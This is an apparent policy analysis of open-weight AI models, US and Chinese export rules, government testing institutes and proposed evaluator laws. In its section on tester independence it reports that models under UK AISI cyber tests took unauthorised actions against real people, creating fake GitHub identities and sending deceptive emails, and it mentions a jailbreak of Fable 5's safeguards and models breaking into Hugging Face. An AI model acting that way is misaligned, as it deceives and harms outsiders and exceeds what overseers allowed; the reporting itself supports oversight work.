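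Letting Chinese models spread in America also carries risks. According to AsiaOne, some American officials and politicians fear that Beijing wants American companies to become dependent on Chinese AI. With open weights this dependence is incomplete, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. But most customers want the next version, and the company would still depend on Chinese laboratories for that.

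Influence over open models improves safety only if the country that has it uses it to make models safer. If American open models became the world's standard but had no better safeguards than Kimi K3, they would be just as useful to attackers. Lambert hopes that the release of a similarly capable American model would shift the discussion from China to the risks. That shift would be an improvement, but the release would also put another capable model in circulation.

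### Distillation and commercial interests

Each side accuses the other of defending its profits, with some justification. Open models create customers for Nvidia's chips, and Forlini notes that these customers will matter more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which sells a programming service based on other companies' models, wants cheaper suppliers. OpenAI sells closed models, but may not want the government to decide which models companies can offer. Shepard (2026) points out that the July 24 letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, although the proposed action against Chinese models prompted it. By early August, 235 companies had signed, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. The signatures show that companies across the industry want cheap models, but they are not evidence about safety.

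Anthropic did not sign. In his reply, Amodei opposed the ban, although he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for controls on chips, mandatory testing of capable models, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. His opposition to the ban deserves somewhat more weight than Nvidia's because it goes against his own commercial interest.

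Critics see self-interest in his position on distillation. Lambert calls the campaign against it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect its business. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation make its cheapest rivals. If the government punished them by cutting off American access to their models, Anthropic would benefit as it would from a ban, even though it opposes one. MacCarthy makes a similar charge in his Just Security article.

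Amodei says a blanket ban would be the wrong remedy for distillation. But he asks only for "policy interventions" to deter it, which could range from fines to sanctions. If a laboratory were put on the Entity List, Americans would need a licence to access its models, so the designation would amount to a ban on those models. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by saying which penalties it supports and whether Americans should remain free to use the weights.

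The evidence against Moonshot is also disputed. The company denies having distilled K3 from other models, and MacCarthy quotes Lambert as saying that Fable 5 came out too late for distilling it to have had much effect on K3. Lambert complains that Anthropic has published little technical evidence. He adds that a company with such powerful technology ought to be able to protect its own service. That doesn't follow, because a model can be very good at hacking while its developer is bad at spotting customers with false identities. Lambert himself notes that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos while Anthropic was still offering it to only a few partners.

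The July 24 signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique and want targeted legal and commercial measures against companies that obtain model outputs unlawfully. MacCarthy suggests that Anthropic take its complaint to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property. The Atlantic Council article instead recommends prosecutions for fraud and trade secret theft. Its writer works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he too has an interest in the outcome.

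Stopping distillation could make people safer, whatever Anthropic's motives. Amodei says distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, an effective crackdown would lengthen the capability lag and give defenders more time. But this benefit would come from preventing distillation, since forbidding Airbnb to run a model that Alibaba has already trained does not make the model less capable.

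### Limits on publication

People use "banning open models" to mean both a ban on use and a limit on publication, so the two are easy to confuse. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on dri.es, compares AI to cars, where governments set safety standards for manufacturers and separately license drivers. It proposes regulating each person according to what that person controls. For an open model, that makes the developer responsible for publication and the user responsible for use. The post argues that governments should block publication only rarely.

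If every country with a leading developer limited publication, most objections to the American ban would no longer apply. Attackers couldn't download the withheld models, defenders would keep the open models they already have, and no country would lose influence to a rival that kept publishing. Concentration of power would still be a problem, and probably a worse one, because the strongest models would all be closed.

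Mowshowitz argues for such a limit, though he doesn't defend the proposed ban on Chinese models and calls Amodei's position "entirely reasonable". He says sufficiently capable open models are unsafe and can't be made safe, because users can easily remove every restriction. He accepts that someone might still think a release worthwhile, and admits that models become dangerous at a higher level of ability than he expected.

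Mowshowitz's claim that "nothing can fix this" is stronger than the evidence supports. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues made a small model much harder to retrain for biological misuse by filtering its training data. Amodei cites modular training as another promising method, and he wants tests to determine whether an open model is too dangerous. But Mowshowitz may well be right about hacking, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its new ability after Moonshot removed the security material from its later training.

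American export controls cover chips and closed American models but can do little about Chinese weights. They could also stop an American developer from publishing a model, since publication makes it available abroad. But the usual licensing system is incompatible with an open release, because the developer would have to check every recipient's identity. Just Security objects that such checks would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can work only at the right points in the supply chain, because developers lose control of the weights once they release them.

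A limit on American publication might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights are mainly instructions for machines, unlike source code, which programmers also use to explain ideas to each other. Another Lawfare article calls language models a form of "pure speech". If courts agreed with the second article, the government would have to show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and limits no more speech than necessary, a test called strict scrutiny.

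*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but it also classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it is published. American courts are very suspicious of such rules. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system from the start. This seems prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system when the government needed it. A rule tied to a measured danger would also be easier to defend than one that covers every open model.

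### China's power over publication

Washington can't stop the leading open developers from publishing weights, because they are Chinese. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government certainly could. The government evidently did not consider models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 too risky to release.

According to Webster, China benefits from these releases because they put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors to Chinese startups, and undercut expensive American models. Chinese companies also lack enough chips to serve all their users while training the next model, and publishing the weights lets other people supply the hardware. American chip controls make Chinese models weaker, but they may therefore also give Chinese developers another reason to publish them.

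Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models out of fear that dissidents will use them. Webster doubts this, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China. He thinks Beijing is more likely to restrict them if they threaten Chinese computer systems. When he wrote this in August, Chinese models were well behind American ones at hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed that gap.

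On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

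These rules would still require a licence, though a simplified one, so they could let Beijing block the release of a model it considered dangerous. They could also become a formality. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared, which suggests the government was not yet trying to stop such releases.

Lambert thinks only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world is far from reaching one. Amodei is more hopeful about an agreement, at least on biological weapons. MacCarthy wants the United States to create an incentive by admitting to its market only models that pass a safety assessment. This would give Washington some leverage over companies that sell services in the country. It would give Washington less leverage over Moonshot's decision to publish its weights, because the company already gives them away and American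 customers provide only part of what it gains from doing so.

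## The American review programme and the independence of government testers

MacCarthy's plan to admit only models that pass a safety assessment depends on the assessor reporting bad results even when a government or a large company would rather not hear them. In June 2026, the United States created a programme to review frontier models before release. The programme relies on a secret threshold and so far excludes open-weight models. The White House has since increased its control over the country's main civilian testers.

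### The order of June 2

President Trump first rejected a draft of the order with a longer review period. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a May draft under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 90 days before its wider release. PBS reports that Trump cancelled the signing because he disliked the text, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

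Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can let the government examine it. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get early access to the model so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

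The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. If the partners get the model two weeks before the public, the government could have had it for 44 days by the public launch.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help a novice make a biological virus would not qualify a model for review. The order also requires the agencies in charge only to consult the Commerce Department, although the department's testing centre, CAISI, already had voluntary testing agreements with several developers. BGR notes that the May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary in the consultation.

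The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government gets no veto and that developers still decide when to release. But the order does not promise that the government will never block a release. The government kept its powers under other laws, and it used one of them against Anthropic ten days later.

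Companies may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives thought skipping it would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials worked out the details. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". That is an exaggeration because companies can legally refuse, but those that need the government's goodwill may not feel free to do so.

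### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The order gave officials 60 days to design the review. They met the deadline but did not publish the resulting framework. The Next Web's *The benchmarks are classified. The thresholds are classified* explains that the framework is unclassified but the White House kept it private. On August 4, officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) reports that companies had already sent back edits to a draft, but they could not scan or photograph the final version and now rely largely on their memory of it.

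Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. One of Axios' sources later summarized the definition as "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies jointly run the review. They want models that are nearly ready for release and keep them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

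Employees would also have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would address a gap, because companies often use powerful models internally before anyone outside has tested them. But the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

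According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. Security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, because developers can train for a test whose questions they know, but not to hide who runs the tests, which models they cover or what happens to the results. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none "to hide how the program works".

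In early September, a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. By then, the companies whose models the government would review had edited a draft of the rules, while most open-source developers had not seen them.

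### Why the review leaves out open models

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models. The exemption is odd because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Press accounts of the August 4 meeting contain no official explanation, so observers have suggested their own.

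One possible reason is that open models were less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models did not yet match the best American products, and Kimi K3's hacking results in July support this. But this explanation became much weaker later in August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may also want more American open models, which its *2025 AI Action Plan* encourages. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, took part in the August meetings, and its chief executive had met Trump and the Commerce Secretary the week before. Nvidia therefore had access to the people making the decision, but this doesn't show that it brought about the exemption.

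Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The framework depends on companies wanting the American government's approval, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek. That explains why the review would not reach Moonshot, but it does not justify exempting Nvidia.

Nolan reports opposite predictions about how the programme will affect competition. Developers of open models might catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles, or they might lose customers who prefer a closed model that the government has reviewed. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model for review.

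The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering including open models. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The White House had not announced the change by early December. As far as the public knows, open models remain exempt, but the framework is unpublished, so officials could have changed it without telling anyone outside the programme.

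### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

The June 12 order against Anthropic shows how the government can stop a release without a licensing system. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. When Fable's safeguards detect a risky request, such as one about hacking or biology, they pass it to an older, weaker model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak that got past these safeguards. The White House responded with the export controls that made Anthropic shut off both models. It lifted the controls about three weeks later.

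There is a good case for acting quickly. If strangers could reach Mythos's hacking abilities through Fable, every day of delay gave attackers more time to use them. The government could also reverse the order once Anthropic had improved the safeguards, so a mistaken order would have left customers without service for a few weeks.

UK AISI jailbroke every system it tested, so a jailbreak alone can't explain why the US government stopped these two models and not others. It may have acted because Mythos was unusually capable or because this jailbreak was unusually easy. A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether the government applied the same standard to every company.

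The Stimson Center points out that the administration turned towards controlling AI after a public clash over the military use of Claude. The timing raised the suspicion that officials were using safety measures to punish an uncooperative company. It doesn't prove that they were, but without a published standard it is hard for Anthropic or anyone else to rule it out.

The warning came from Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic and develops competing models. Amazon may have been right about the flaw, but a government that acts on one company's complaint about another needs a tester both companies can trust to check it, even if the check comes after an emergency order.

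### American review before British tests

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said it was working with the government to give more American and foreign partners access as quickly as possible.

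A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official defended the request "because they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The aim is reasonable for a model that might find flaws in American government networks. A short delay would do little harm if British testers still got the model well before its release.

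If the American review takes up most of the period before launch, UK AISI may receive the model too late to influence the developer's decision. The institute can't insist on earlier access, because companies give it access voluntarily. It was already unclear in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

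The request showed that the White House can delay a foreign tester's work just by asking two companies. It did not end British testing of American models, as UK AISI has published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models.

Testers depend much less on developers once anyone can download a model's weights, but by then a test can no longer prevent the release. UK AISI needed nobody's permission to test Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot had published the weights, and its results came out almost five weeks after the weights did.

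### Who directs the Commerce Department's testers

On November 8, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously (carried by ABC News). The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. On September 29, he ordered the government to adopt the term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

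Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

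Kratsios and Cairncross both have interests that could conflict with neutral testing. Kratsios has publicly accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and CAISI tests Moonshot's models. Cairncross's office asked that new American models be kept from British testers. The administration also prefers cooperation with AI companies to regulation, as Vice President JD Vance emphasised in September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A damning report on an American model would make that policy harder to defend.

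CAISI is poorly placed to resist such pressure. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since then. By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Some of its findings still reached the public, such as its confirmation of Anthropic's conclusion about GLM-5.3, but that came out through a news site, which makes it harder to check than a full report.

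The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the director of national intelligence leads the force and that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary.

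Some people think closer ties to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, since the June order barely mentions the centre. But the centre's staff could advise the White House without letting it decide what they publish. Critics fear that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The evidence shows that such political interference has become easier, but the Associated Press gives no example of it.

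### How independent the two institutes are

These events suggest four conditions for an independent tester:

- **Separation from the developer.** The tester gains nothing from a good result, and the developer can't block the test or edit the report.
- **Separation from political direction.** Officials may decide what the tester works on, but they can't change or suppress its findings.
- **Published methods and results.** Outsiders can check how the tester reached its conclusions, though the test questions may stay secret.
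- **Secure funding.** The tester has enough money to do the work and doesn't risk losing it after an unwelcome report.

| Condition | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the developer | Partial: sells no models, but needs companies' consent to test closed models before release | Partial, for the same reasons |
| Separation from political direction | Weak: White House officials oversee staff, and there is no permanent director | Fairly good: no known interference with its findings, but the White House can delay its access |
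| Published methods and results | Weak since the summer: no regular reports, and the June order's benchmark is classified | Good: detailed reports on open and closed models |
| Secure funding | Weak: $10 million a year | Good: about eight times as much, though a government could cut it |

UK AISI's score for openness rests partly on an embarrassing report about its own testing. Nolan describes how, during the institute's cyber tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It disclosed what happened and began building stricter network controls and live monitoring. Publishing its own mistakes makes a tester's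 reports about others more believable, but the episode also shows that testers need supervision.

UK AISI's independence from political direction is less certain. It also belongs to a government, and British ministers might one day want to soften a report about an American company to please the US government. Nobody has reported such a case, but the institute may not yet have faced a serious conflict like this.

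The four conditions can also conflict. CAISI could solve its funding problem by charging the companies it tests, but it would then depend on them, as private auditors often depend on their clients. Government funding avoids that dependence but gives politicians influence. Security agencies know more about real attacks than a civilian body does, but they publish less.

Representative Lori Trahan wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, where it can be "seen and questioned", and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to do so. This would be better than leaving it with the NSA, but it isn't enough, because White House officials gained influence over CAISI even though it belongs to a civilian department. The law would also have to protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome result and set a deadline for publishing reports.

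Until then, joint testing offers some protection. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 together, which makes it more trustworthy than one from CAISI alone, because an American official who wanted to change the conclusions would have had to persuade the British institute too. If American officials examine new American models before British testers can, the models that the White House has most reason to protect will lack that check when it matters most.

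## Proposals to give independent evaluators access and power

Independent evaluation can replace a general ban on open-weight models, because testers can tell dangerous models from harmless ones, but officials would still need the power to stop a dangerous release. If they can block a model because of a test result, the test is part of a release restriction, though a much narrower one than a ban.

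The main proposals differ in who chooses the tester and how easily anyone can act on a bad result. Several would work worse for open models than for closed ones because they allow a test or an order to come after the weights are public.

### Six designs

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose that auditors with deep access to confidential information check a developer's claims about safety and security. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

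In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a system of licensed private evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support that draft, according to the legal research institute LawAI. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in committee.

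Anthropic circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The European Union's AI Act already places duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply.

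The other two designs are tiered release schemes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes making models more open as developers show that the models are safe. Tse and colleagues, at Concordia AI and Z.ai, sort models into green, yellow and red zones.

| Design | Who tests | Standard | After a bad result |
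|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier auditing | Outside auditors | The developer's claims and outside standards | Auditors have no power to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluators | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model if the danger is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators without a licence | None that the government can set | The Commerce Department can ask a court to block the model |
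| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | Legal duties, explained in a voluntary code | Fines, or an order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Centre for Future Generations | Developers and government institutes | Thresholds developed by the institutes | Access for vetted users only, or no release |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | The developer, with outside auditors for the most capable models | Red, yellow and green zones | The developer stages or suspends the release |

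### Who chooses the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own evaluator, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The main protection against this is that evaluators need a licence. To get one, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It can lose the licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the recommended corrections. This gives evaluators a reason to report problems even when their clients don't want them to.

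The licence matters even more because the bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Evaluators could change their methods as models improve, without waiting for Congress.

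Anthropic's draft does not require evaluators to be licensed. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft forbids developers to make payment depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time. Either bill could reduce this problem by having a public body collect a fee from developers and assign the evaluators.

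Licensing could also expose evaluators to political pressure, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. The White House has already increased its control over CAISI, which is part of the same department. A future administration might threaten the licence of an evaluator whose findings it disliked, so the bill does more to separate evaluators from developers than from political direction.

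Both bills would also override state laws on audits, safety disclosures and incident reports for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples. If the federal evaluators were weak, states couldn't require stricter ones. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* calls this override controversial and criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a law overriding state rules should at least let federal rules evolve, which Anthropic's draft would not.

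### Access and timing

The FRONTIER Act would let an evaluator demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to the developer's systems. The evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

Such access currently depends on the developer's goodwill, so the developer can end it. Anthropic is giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees, which is far more than most testers get, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

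Outsiders still need a developer's cooperation when its models are open-weight. They can download the weights after release, but they can't see the training data, the developer's own test results or the weights of the next model. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could therefore reveal a lot about developers of open-weight models too.

The timing of the FRONTIER Act's assessments is a serious weakness for open models. The evaluator has to report at least every six months, but a model doesn't have to pass a test before release, and the developer's own safety report may come out the same day as the model. So a company could publish a model's weights months before the next outside assessment. If the model were closed, the company could still fix or withdraw it after that assessment.

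The bill partly addresses this by listing the publication of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that requires a new risk assessment. A company that had offered a model as a closed service and then decided to publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would need a new safety report. Officials could also demand an outside assessment, but they wouldn't have to, and the company could publish the weights without waiting for the result. A fixed waiting period between an outside worst-case test and the publication of weights would close this gap.

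### Blocking a release

The FRONTIER Act requires an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through means such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The Secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a fuller investigation. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day.

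Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds for harm but a slower procedure. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

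There is a reasonable case for involving a court. The government's June 12 order forced Anthropic to shut off two models without a published standard, and a judge might have demanded better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks the draft shows that Anthropic fears government action against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

But a law can protect developers without making officials wait for a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspended developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. The bill would also stop the government from using other powers to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for the government to repeat the June order without giving reasons.

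Court delays matter more for open models, because a late ruling can still stop a closed model but can't recall published weights. Moonshot published K3's weights four days after UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment. If a court had taken two weeks to decide a similar case, the weights would have been public before it ruled, unless the judge had temporarily blocked their release. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no special procedure for open weights.

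The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for at least one qualified independent evaluator. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also wanted the government to have authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. Hashim considers the October draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. On December 1, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again publicly called for federal rules.

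No order can undo the publication of a model's weights. A suspension under the FRONTIER Act would cover retrained versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else with a downloaded copy could ignore it. The European Commission's power to recall a model has the same practical limit.

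### Which open models the laws would reach

The FRONTIER Act makes no exception for open weights, but its requirement to use a licensed evaluator probably wouldn't apply to most of the leading open developers. It would cover only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill targets only a "handful of companies". Smaller developers would have lighter duties, such as publishing safety reports.

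Even those duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K3 uses about 103 billion parameters per token, so it would have to train on about 162 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 103 billion)), roughly ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 in 2025. This estimate is crude, especially for the later stages of training, but K3 may well fall below the threshold.

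Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. This is a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

Anthropic's June proposal had a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which K3 would cross after training on about 16 trillion tokens. The EU presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risk. Anthropic's proposal would have covered companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

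European law exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate and attack their own models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who substantially changes a model's capabilities or risks can become legally responsible for the new version. This rule could work well for a company that adapts Qwen for its customers, but not for an anonymous person who posts a version without safeguards.

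The duty to report incidents is also unclear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the law defines a serious incident for complete AI systems but not for the models inside them. Even with a better definition, the developer of an open model might never hear about an incident, because other people build and run the systems that use it. Özcan and colleagues note that the code of practice therefore emphasises safeguards before release and warnings to later users.

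Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing another American bill, which may have a narrower scope. Cruz said it concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If the final text left out cyberattacks, it would not cover the danger from open models for which there is the most evidence.

### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a choice between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, developers could allow downloads only by vetted researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do. Other researchers could experiment with the model on a controlled server without getting the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

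Controlled servers are more secure than vetted downloads, because every download creates another copy that could leak. If 500 researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 92% (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within weeks of its release to approved researchers. Vetted downloads therefore suit models whose leak would be tolerable, while the most dangerous models are better kept on a controlled server.

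Tse and colleagues set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A closed developer can exclude some users and monitor the rest, whereas publication gives the model to every kind of attacker at once. They want developers to find out before release what attackers could get from a modified version. A model rated green can be published immediately, one rated yellow needs staged or restricted access, and one rated red has to wait. They cite GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back while selected security companies tested it.

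They also want developers to consider how well society can withstand a model's misuse. This makes sense, but a country with fast software updates and strict DNA screening might cope with a model that would do great damage elsewhere, and a developer can't keep published weights from spreading across borders.

Z.ai's involvement makes the framework more significant because a leading open developer has accepted in writing that some models should not be released. But Z.ai would decide for itself which zone its models belong in. That leaves it a lot of discretion, as with GLM-5.3, which it published after two weeks even though the model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

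The framework also omits loss of control from its list of risks, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. A model could therefore get a green rating without anyone having examined whether publishing it increases the main long-run risk. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, includes a model that evades human control in its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Why testing is better than a general ban

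A test can identify dangerous models whether or not their weights are public. A ban on open models would not have stopped the closed OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and it would have taken away many harmless models that small companies and researchers use. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one. A common test would at least hold both companies to the same standard.

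Unlike a ban, tests also give defenders useful information, even when they don't affect a model's release. If a report shows that a model can exploit a certain kind of software, companies know what to repair first. Tests of closed models are especially useful because they show which abilities open models are likely to have several months later.

Testing can also win wider agreement. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, Amodei wants mandatory tests although he opposes a ban on Chinese models, and Z.ai has endorsed full-access audits. This agreement may weaken once a test blocks a valuable model, since a threshold is easy to support before anyone applies it. Still, China is much more likely to accept a common test than an American ban aimed at its companies.

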